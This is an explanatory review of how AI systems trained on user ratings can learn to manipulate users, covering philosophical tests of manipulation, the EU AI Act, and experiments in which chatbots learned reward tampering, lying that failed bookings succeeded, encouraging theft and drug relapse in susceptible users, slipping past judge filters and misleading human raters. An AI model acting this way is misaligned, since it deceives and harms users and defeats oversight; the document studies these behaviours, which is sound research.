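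Satisfying the user's initial standards can also require changing the user. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, and he will then hate being one. The system has done what he originally wanted, but it keeps doing badly by his new standards.

Under the last objective in the table, a system may act only if every possible version of the user would prefer the result to what would happen without the system. This permits priming in the bus example but rules out conspiracy theories for Bob. However, some possible version of the user would often object, so the system couldn't act. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical in some settings. They add that this problem can't be resolved mathematically, because the numbers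 in Bob's example could equally describe a change that most people would welcome.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether users have an original set of standards to protect. They review evidence that people often form preferences while choosing, using tools and answering questions. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. If so, the closing question of a telephone survey may help create the opinion it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran also point out that schools and public health campaigns try to change preferences on purpose, often with good reason. They argue that designers should control how systems influence people's values over time, aiming for changes that people endorse on reflection. But someone still has to decide what counts as reflection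 and how to tell when a system has influenced what people conclude.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population whose members differ and influence one another. A designer must also decide how much each person's standards should count.

### From incentive to behaviour

A system has an incentive to change its users if doing so would raise its reward, even if it never learns to do so. The incentive therefore doesn't prove that a particular system will change its users.

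To learn this, a system needs an action that affects users in the relevant way. NJFun had few because its prompts were fixed, whereas a chatbot that writes its own sentences has many. The system also has to try the action often enough to detect the benefit. In the one-call example, if ratings varied only as the table shows, about 60 calls of each kind would make the 0.3 gap between flattery and priming twice its standard error. Real ratings vary more, but NJFun's training provided about 155 calls for each of its two greetings, so an experiment of that size might well be enough.

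Finally, training has to credit the higher reward to the action that caused it. This is easy if flattery works at once. It is harder if flattery works only on the next call, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that even a program that treats every call separately can sometimes learn from such delayed effects.

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. They call an incentive for such behaviour "hidden" if the learner wouldn't pick it up even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. A revealed incentive may still have no effect, perhaps because the learner has too little data.

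In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. An agent that learns only from the current round should never cooperate, and agents trained in the basic way almost never did. The researchers then trained many agents side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent still learned only from the current round. The selection process favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

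Some agents learned to cooperate without any selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, the method Walker used for ELVIS, agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so it overestimates the value of cooperating now.

Both mechanisms could affect a service that scores each call separately. If the system flatters most callers, returning callers are already more lenient, and training may credit their higher ratings to the flattery in the current call. A company that tests several versions and keeps the one with the best ratings may also, over a few months, select for slow effects on users that no single version was trained to produce.

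Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. But this held only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate; below that level, selection led to less change than ordinary training did. A weak system that doesn't change its users is therefore poor evidence of what a stronger one will do. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports another simulation, in which a standard Q-learning program learned to change users' preferences. In both studies, the researchers designed simulated users whom recommendations could change, so the results show what learning programs can discover but not how easily real people change.

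The opportunity to tamper with a reward can also do damage when agents do not seem to learn to exploit it. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents solved a task in all 20 runs when they could not tamper with their reward, but in only 4 of 20 when an extra action let them do so. Late in training, the agents with this action used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice, and their overall behaviour remained fairly random. They seem to have failed to learn the task rather than become skilled at tampering. No person supplied the reward, so the experiment does not show how easily a system could learn to influence a human rater.

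A learner can change its users without intending to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which depends on whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something, from intention, which depends on why an agent chose its policy. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues likewise allow that a system may not need advanced causal reasoning to act on such an incentive. A telephone service could learn from a few hundred ratings to flatter its callers without representing their standards at all.

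## Tests for telling design from manipulation

A telephone service can gain from changing either its callers' words or their judgement, and a causal influence diagram doesn't show which of these changes is manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several tests, but some count ordinary prompts as manipulation and others exclude some plain lies.

In everyday speech, people who call an influence manipulative are criticising how it is exerted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, separates how to identify manipulation from when and why it is wrong. Suppose an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. The method may be wrong in itself and still justified, because the lives at stake outweigh that wrong. A test can therefore identify manipulation without settling whether manipulation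 is ever justified.

### Five cases

The tests are easiest to compare when applied to the same cases. Suppose that in each case, a learning program adopted the tactic because it scored higher that way.

- The menu: a telephone bank tells callers to say "balance", "statement" or "others". Its score is the share of calls that succeed.
- The synonym swap: a bus service keeps mishearing the word "following", so it starts to say "next" in its own prompts without telling callers why. Its score is also the share of calls that succeed.
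- The secret rule: an inventory program answers "I don't understand" to requests it could carry out, until users copy its own wording. Its score is the share of requests that match that wording.
- The flattering close: a bus service fails to find a caller's bus, then says that most callers are delighted with the service, which is false, and asks for a rating. The rating is its score.
- The agreeable chatbot: a man who distrusts doctors wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets and asks a chatbot whether that would be all right. The chatbot has learned that he gives high ratings for agreement, and it replies that he knows his own body best.

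The menu comes from Hone and Baber's banking experiment, the synonym swap from Lopes and colleagues, and the secret rule from Zoltan-Ford's study. People rather than programs chose the menu and the secret rule, however.

### Influence that the person doesn't notice

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they describe it as influencing people in ways those people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They define it this way because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it even if they would want to.

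The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects this view but grants that it solves a problem. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, since persuaders give reasons and coercers make threats. If manipulation could also be open, it would be hard to distinguish from the other two. Someone who sees the influence seems to have been persuaded if they go along willingly and coerced if they can't resist.

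By this test the menu is not manipulation, because callers know what the bank wants them to say. The synonym swap is harder to classify, because callers hear the word "next" but don't know that the system chose it to change their vocabulary, and they would have trouble finding out. Hardly anyone in Yakura and colleagues' experiment remarked on the chatbot's choice of words. If being hidden is enough to make an influence manipulative, lexical priming is manipulation, even though designers publish the technique and nobody in the field objects. If it is only one of several requirements, the test can't separate the synonym swap from the flattering close, because the purpose of both is hidden.

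The fact that a prompt must contain some word doesn't show that a designer may choose the word for its effect. A designer might defend priming by saying that the service has to call the bus something. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it might as well be the healthy food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door. Jones's shove is wrong because of what it does to his rival, so a fair judgement of the synonym swap has to consider what it does to the caller.

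The most common objection to the hidden-influence view is that guilt trips manipulate people openly. In a case that Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know exactly what he is doing and why. A telephone service could do the same by ending every call with "I'll be in trouble if you say anything less than 'good'."

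Defenders can reply that Janice either couldn't resist, in which case her father coerced her, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it stretches the word "coercion", because her father took no option away from her and threatened her with nothing except his own worry.

Klenk further objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in that car. Under this definition, whether he is manipulating her would depend on how alert she is. The flattering close would likewise manipulate a trusting caller but not a sceptical one, although the service said the same thing to both for the same reason. Klenk also expects the definition to lead to bad policy, because it suggests that the public could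 abolish manipulation by becoming more watchful, which is politically easier than restraining manipulators.

Some philosophers respond that only the manipulator's intentions have to be hidden. This would cover a false friend such as Iago in *Othello*. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and nagging is a standard example of manipulation.

### Influence that bypasses or corrupts reasoning

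On another view, manipulation works without engaging the person's reasoning. The clearest case would be an imaginary subliminal advertisement that made people buy Coke. Hardly anything qualifies if the influence must bypass reasoning entirely, because charm, exaggeration and guilt trips all leave people thinking about what to do. However, counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include far too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify, and a photograph of a diseased lung may put a smoker off without telling her anything new, but few people would call either manipulation.

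The synonym swap bypasses reasoning in the loose sense that callers don't weigh "next" against "following" before choosing "next". But people rarely choose such words by reasoning, so the system hasn't displaced any deliberation.

A more promising version holds that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse. Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the decision, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. On this view, often called the trickery account, deception is one kind of manipulation.

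The trickery account separates the cases better than hiddenness does. "Next" is as good a word as "following", so a caller who switches has made no mistake. The flattering close gives callers a false belief and encourages them to use it when judging a failed call. The chatbot encourages the man to believe that stopping his tablets is safe. The secret rule is also trickery, because users come to believe that the program can't understand sentences it could have acted on.

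Even priming might fail this test through an unintended side effect. If Lopes and colleagues' new primes gave callers a mistaken impression of speed, they made callers' judgement of the service slightly less accurate.

The strongest counterexamples to the trickery account involve pressure. If a service asked for a better rating again and again until the caller gave in, it would not have given him any false beliefs. He would know that the call had gone badly and say "good" to stop the requests. Several philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle (2025) answers that both lead people into mistakes, since someone who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement. It isn't clear that giving in to nagging is always a mistake, because peace and quiet may be worth giving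 in for.

Philosophers who hold the trickery account also disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the belief or reason as faulty, or whether it must actually be faulty. Only the version that requires an actual fault is much use for learning programs. NJFun's program, for example, estimated reward but did not assess whether a caller's belief was true.

### Indifference to the person's reasons

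Klenk proposes to look at what the manipulator leaves out. On his account, an influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
2. The manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A salesman who believes a customer has good reasons to buy a car still manipulates her if he would have used the same sales pitch whether or not it showed her those reasons. This account covers both guilt trips and hidden tricks, because in each case the manipulator picks whatever method works.

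In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) looks at the function of an influence instead of the intention behind it, so the test also suits machines. Some websites make a subscription easy to start and tiresome to cancel. The function of the cancellation page is to keep people paying, whatever the individual designers intended. A video service's "watch next" suggestions likewise have the function of holding attention, and nothing in the system checks whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch it.

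By this test, the synonym swap, the secret rule, the flattering close and the agreeable chatbot are all manipulative. Whether the menu is manipulative is debatable. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election, and he thinks she still acts manipulatively. A program that chose the menu only because it raised the program's score seems manipulative for the same reason. But the menu raised the score by telling callers which words would work, so the program chose it partly because it showed callers a reason.

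Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. Parents of small children, for example, often use whatever works to get a child into a coat, since the child can't yet follow the reasons. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation, but he uses the word neutrally and says that such manipulation may often be permissible. He also acknowledges the danger of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative. Because the test is neutral and includes nearly all prompts, a designer would need a further test to decide which ones to remove.

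Klenk's more useful suggestion is to apply the test by comparing what the system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. With that aim, the bus service would have replaced the flattering close with "I'm sorry, I couldn't find your bus. How would you rate this call?", and the chatbot would have told the man what the tablets are for. Instead of swapping synonyms, the service could have said "I understand 'next' better than 'following'", which is the same kind of prompt as the menu. Callers would then probably have said "next" anyway, so the open and hidden methods lead to the same result. In the cases of the flattering close and the chatbot, the two methods lead to different results.

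### Harm, or losing what one wants

Designers might prefer to ask only whether anyone was harmed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition on which an action harms people if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. By this definition, the synonym swap causes no harm, since callers are more likely to get their bus times, but the secret rule causes a little, because users waste effort on rejected requests.

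This test fails to count the flattering close as manipulation. The call has already failed when the service tells its lie, and the caller loses nothing by saying "good" instead of "bad". The test could also count harm to other people, since the operator may see the high ratings and leave the fault unrepaired. But the verdict would then depend on what the operator does with the ratings, and the lie would pass the test whenever nobody read them.

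Manipulation can benefit the person being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may be right to do it, but it would have been better to find another way. There would be no reason to prefer another way if manipulation were wrong only when it does harm, a view that hardly any philosophers defend.

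A related test depends on what the person wants. In his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, Robert Goodin asked whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the people subject to it. The second question can be hard to answer. The man with the tablets wanted to hear that he could stop taking them, and the chatbot told him he could, but he presumably also wants to avoid a stroke.

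Measuring harm to someone's beliefs or preferences also requires a baseline. If the baseline is how the person was before using the system, every significant change counts as harm, so a news service would count as harming its readers by keeping them informed. If the baseline is how the person would have developed without the system, someone has to decide what they would have used instead. For a bus information service, that could be a human operator, a printed timetable or a competitor's speech recogniser.

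### The four axes and the verdicts

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but don't settle on one definition. A system has intent, in their sense, if it behaves as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

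Each axis has difficulties. An incentive to manipulate isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. It isn't necessary either, because language models learn from novels and internet posts in which people manipulate each other, and a model may imitate them without being rewarded for it. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may lead them to say yes. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in people are bad.

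The table applies all the tests to the five cases. It counts a tactic as intended if the trained system uses it consistently because it improves the score.

| Case | Hidden? | Effect on reasoning | Indifferent to reasons? | Harm to the user? | Axes present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | No | None | Disputed | No | Incentive, intent |
| Synonym swap | Yes | Bypasses it | Yes | No | Incentive, intent, covertness |
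| Secret rule | The rule is, the rejections aren't | Corrupts it | Yes | Slight | Incentive, intent, covertness, slight harm |
| Flattering close | Yes, unless the caller sees through it | Corrupts it | Yes | No | Incentive, intent, covertness |
| Agreeable chatbot | Usually | Corrupts it | Yes | Yes, if he stops and falls ill | All four |

Incentive and intent appear in every row because of how the cases are set up. Any tactic that a program learns from its score is one that raised the score. For learned behaviour, then, covertness and harm have to be the main tests for telling manipulation from design.

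The four axes can't distinguish the synonym swap from the flattering close, because the two match on all of them. A definition of manipulation that requires all four axes excludes both, and one that drops harm includes both. But the synonym swap helps people catch a bus, while the flattering close is a lie told to get a better score. Of the tests in the table, only the effect on reasoning separates them.

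That is a good argument for using the trickery account in this field, but not for using it alone. The account would not count nagging callers for ratings as manipulation, and designers still need a standard for what counts as a sound judgement of a telephone call. The unnecessary confirmation questions that some NJFun callers found reassuring remain hard to classify. It is usually reasonable for a caller to conclude that the system understood because it checked. But if the system asks only because reassured callers give better ratings, the question is no longer evidence of care.

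### Consent to the goal and consent to the means

People can agree to have a system influence them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. It would be odd to call the resulting recommendations manipulation just because they change what the user does. People who call a bus information service have also agreed to something, since they want a bus time and presumably accept some questions to get it.

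But agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every way of reaching it. Someone who signs up for help with mathematics hasn't agreed to messages saying that their parents would be ashamed of them. The woman who has left her partner has the same goal as the friend who manipulates her, which makes the manipulation easier to excuse, but it still matters which method the friend uses.

People can also agree to the means, provided they know roughly what those are. Theatre audiences expect actors to play on their emotions, and footballers expect opponents to feint, without being told of each trick in advance. For the synonym swap, a general notice that the service uses words it recognises well would probably be enough, and few callers seem likely to object. But a notice that the service praises itself to raise its ratings would probably ruin the effect of the flattering close, so that tactic depends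 on callers not having agreed to it. Callers also didn't ring to give a rating, so their wish to catch a bus doesn't imply agreement to the tactic.

The secret rule falls between these. Zoltan-Ford's restricted participants seemed to consent, since they said they hadn't felt hampered, but they believed the limits were real. Consent is worth less when it rests on a false belief that the other party supplied. Medical ethicists take the same view of patients whose doctors have manipulated them into agreeing to treatment. If the program had said "I could carry that out, but please use my wording", some participants might still have agreed, and others might have asked why they should bother.

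### What intent can mean for a learned policy

Some definitions of manipulation require an intention to lead someone astray, but philosophers have doubts about this requirement even for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and that seems to be their purpose, although Joan doesn't consciously plan it. Marcia Baron argues that wanting people to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it is enough for manipulation.

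Requiring intent for manipulation is especially hard to apply to a learned policy. If a policy can't intend anything and so can't manipulate, a company could escape blame for manipulating people by leaving it to a learning program. Carroll and colleagues think that dropping the requirement altogether goes too far the other way. A program tries things at random while it is learning, as NJFun did with its training callers, so it might flatter someone once by accident, whereas a trained system that flatters every dissatisfied caller does so systematically. Their notion of intent is meant to mark this difference without implying that the system has a mind.

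The difficulty is in the details. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Henry Ashton, based on criminal law, on which a system intends a result if four things are true:

1. It could have acted otherwise.
2. It can observe when the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it.

Suppose a system like NJFun learned the flattering close. It could have said something else, and it can observe that ratings are higher after the flattering line. If a learned estimate of reward counts as foresight, then on Ashton's definition the system intends the higher rating. It does not intend to make the caller more lenient, because it cannot observe that change. The result for the synonym swap is nearly the reverse, because the service can detect in the recogniser's output that callers have started to say "next". Under this definition, the intention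 to influence people would therefore be clearer in the harmless synonym swap than in the flattering lie.

Another test draws on Kenton and colleagues, who describe agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. One could apply this to the flattering close by retraining the system on simulated callers whose ratings ignore flattery. If the new system drops the line, the original used it because of its effect on callers' judgement. If it keeps the line, the reason lies elsewhere, perhaps in an accident of training. The test requires neither a guess at what the program foresees nor access to its inner workings, but the simulated callers must resemble real ones in the relevant way.

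Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that an algorithm could be called manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. A service that trains on ratings would then be judged by whether anyone checked what the ratings were rewarding.

### Manipulation without reward tampering, and the reverse

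Carroll and colleagues list reward tampering as a concept related to manipulation but separate from it. Simple cases show why the two are separate, even though the flattering close is an example of both.

A shop's chatbot that is rewarded for the number of sales might learn to tell hesitant customers that they will let their children down if they don't buy the larger car seat. This would be a guilt trip, and also trickery if the smaller seat is just as safe. The chatbot would be manipulating customers without tampering with its reward, because the shop wanted sales, the sales are genuine, and the system counts them correctly.

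A telephone service that is allowed to end calls might learn to hang up on callers after a failure, before they reach the rating question. Its average rating would rise because only satisfied callers would be left to give one. This is tampering, because it interferes with the process that produces the reward. But the service wouldn't have changed any caller's beliefs, standards or feelings to get a better rating, and the callers it cut off would still rate it poorly if asked.

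The agreeable chatbot manipulates the man whatever its developers intended. It also tampers with its reward if they meant his ratings to measure the quality of the advice. If they only wanted to please him, the reward worked as intended, but he is no better off.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains a legal test of its own. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

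1. It deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. It has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. It does so in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to others.

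The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act covers providers who place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban in force. The amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

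The legal test combines hiddenness, corrupted reasoning and significant harm. The harm requirement alone excludes four of the five cases. The menu also uses no forbidden technique. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommends a broad definition of "subliminal" that includes influence whose workings people are unlikely to notice, and the synonym swap might meet it. The swap does not meet the narrow definition, which requires people to be unaware of the stimulus itself, because callers hear the word "next". Under either definition, it does no significant harm. The secret rule and the flattering close are deceptive, and the flattering close even changes which rating the user gives, but a few wasted requests or an undeserved "good" are not significant harm. A simple program that follows only rules written by people may not count as an AI system under the Act at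 all, which would exclude Zoltan-Ford's original program.

The agreeable chatbot could fall under the ban if the man stops his tablets and has a stroke, but a court would also have to find that he would have decided differently without the chatbot. This is hard to show when the chatbot told him what he wanted to hear, because he was already leaning towards stopping.

The word "purposefully" is a second obstacle if nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to mislead anyone. Franklin and colleagues propose interpreting it in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, and define intent by how the system behaves. On that reading, a chatbot that consistently flatters users because flattery earns good ratings is acting purposefully. The Act refers to a technique's effect as well as its objective, and recital 29 in its preamble adds that providers need not have intended the harm. The same recital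 covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the EU, unlike Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, accepts that manipulation can be overt.

Article 5(1)(b) also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities where significant harm is likely. The European Parliament's 2023 draft, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, included vulnerabilities due to "known or predicted personality traits". The final text mentions only age, disability and social or economic situation. A man who is easy to sway because he distrusts doctors would have had a better claim under the draft. Franklin and colleagues criticise the ban for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change what people want now and affect what they do only much later, when the connection would be hard to prove.

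Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent the harm that chatbots do through long conversations. The Act recognises harm that builds up over time, but a chatbot might deepen someone's low mood over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant, and no single reply would look like a prohibited technique. Krook also doesn't expect much from the Act's transparency rules, which require that users be told they are talking to a machine. People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and he cites evidence that labelling it as one may even increase their trust in it.

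## What language models trained on human approval learned to do

Because a language model writes its own sentences, researchers can test whether training on approval leads it to influence the people who approve.

A chatbot can gain more approval by pleasing people as they already are, for example by adopting a more cheerful tone, or by changing what they believe, want or do. Such changes may fade when the conversation ends. Most studies recorded approval, but only a few followed people over time.

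### Ratings from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test conversations. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The conversations were one or two exchanges long and came in four kinds:

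- Therapy: a user tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, theft or violence, wants encouragement and rates it highly.
- Booking: a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to give low ratings if the chatbot mentions it.
- Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
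- Politics: a user asks a question that reveals their opinion and rewards agreement.

In each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations and updated the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They used a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only examples marked good or bad, the kind of data that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons supply. Nobody told the chatbot to flatter or deceive. It found better-rated replies only through random variation in its own output.

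Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked for permission to take medication from her pharmacy and sell it for gambling money. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan, and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

In the booking conversations, the chatbot learned to respond to errors by claiming the booking had succeeded, asking for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or bringing up the weather to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice conversations, it left out the risks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead. Williams and colleagues found the same tendencies in the Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

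The therapy and politics users got an answer they already wanted, so the chatbot pleased them without needing to change them. The booking users came away with a false belief. Only the advice conversations clearly show a change in what users did, because those users began undecided. None of these effects could outlast the conversation, since the simulated users existed only during it.

For a similar reason, Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering". They think "tampering" suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in people's values. In their view, the chatbot exploited a flaw in how users give feedback without changing the users' standards, though they grant that either description fits the mathematics.

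### Picking out the susceptible users

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom gave sensible feedback. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, and the profiles described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else suitable advice.

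The chatbot could learn to target susceptible users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one variant, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward harmful encouragement. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

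Behaviour this selective is hard to find by sampling. Someone who read 50 random conversations from the 2% experiment would find, on average, one susceptible user. Standard benchmarks also missed it when Williams and colleagues tested their models for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whether or not they are right. The scores often barely changed even when every user in training was susceptible, and when only 2% were, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

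Other evidence suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) used 13,590 scenarios to rank six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. However, behaviour learned in one task can spread to others. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on advice conversations went on to lie consistently about bookings, which it had never been trained on.

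Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. One user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of falling asleep at work. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the reasoning included a plan to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", and the chatbot told him to take a small hit. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot urged him not to relapse.

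Such openly self-serving reasoning was rare. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. The researchers had to press it hard to explain its motives, and the reasoning a model writes down may not match the process that produced its answer. So the reasoning traces are weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

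### Safety training and automated judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm without giving up user feedback. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

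The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general question about harm, a list of principles, and a five-point scale. They also tried turning the rejected conversations into examples to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best everywhere.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge could see all of the booking tool's errors and had been told that hiding them from the user was deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through. A user who hears doubts about the weather in New York may never learn that there was an error, whereas a user who is falsely told that a booking succeeded will find out at the airport.

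The therapy and politics results are more surprising, because there the judge did remove most of the plainly harmful conversations, and the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that were left. A filter removes the examples it detects, but the remaining conversations most like them still get higher ratings.

### The limits of simulated users

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some features of these experiments are unrealistic. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up a risky habit don't reliably enjoy it. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions, and their results don't measure how often it would. A rating from a program also doesn't show whether a person would have believed the lie or followed the advice.

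*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far simulated users differ from the people they stand in for. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each person from a profile. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o picked the same favourite as the person it was playing 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It also ranked the first chatbot listed as best in 44.9% of trials and the last one listed as best in 7.2%, whereas people showed little preference for any position.

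The simulated users were also more sycophantic towards the chatbot, averaging 3.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the humans. If other simulated users are equally agreeable, experiments with them may exaggerate how easily a chatbot can win approval. They may also miss some of the danger, because in the human conversations, sycophancy on one side tended to be followed by more on the other. With simulated users, the chatbot became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Williams and colleagues used different models to play their users, so these figures don't measure the error in their experiments.

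Longer conversations might give a chatbot time to influence users gradually. Williams and colleagues tried training on up to ten exchanges, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two did. They attribute this result to their training method and expect better methods to change it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes more successful training over several exchanges, again with simulated users. The reward model's score kept rising, but a separate measure of quality, MindEval, improved at first and then declined. The chatbot relied partly on the same tricks as in training on single replies, such as asking several questions at once and presenting questions as a choice of options. These tricks exploited weaknesses in the reward model, which is different from changing the user over time.

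### Raters who approved more wrong answers

A chatbot that fools a scoring program may not fool a person. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could mislead human raters on tasks where the right answer was known. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it.

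The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer in general, and the other predicted how people would judge this kind of argument. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programming model. Since raters mostly ran a couple of simple tests, the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

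In all three cases, raters approved more answers after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
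| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
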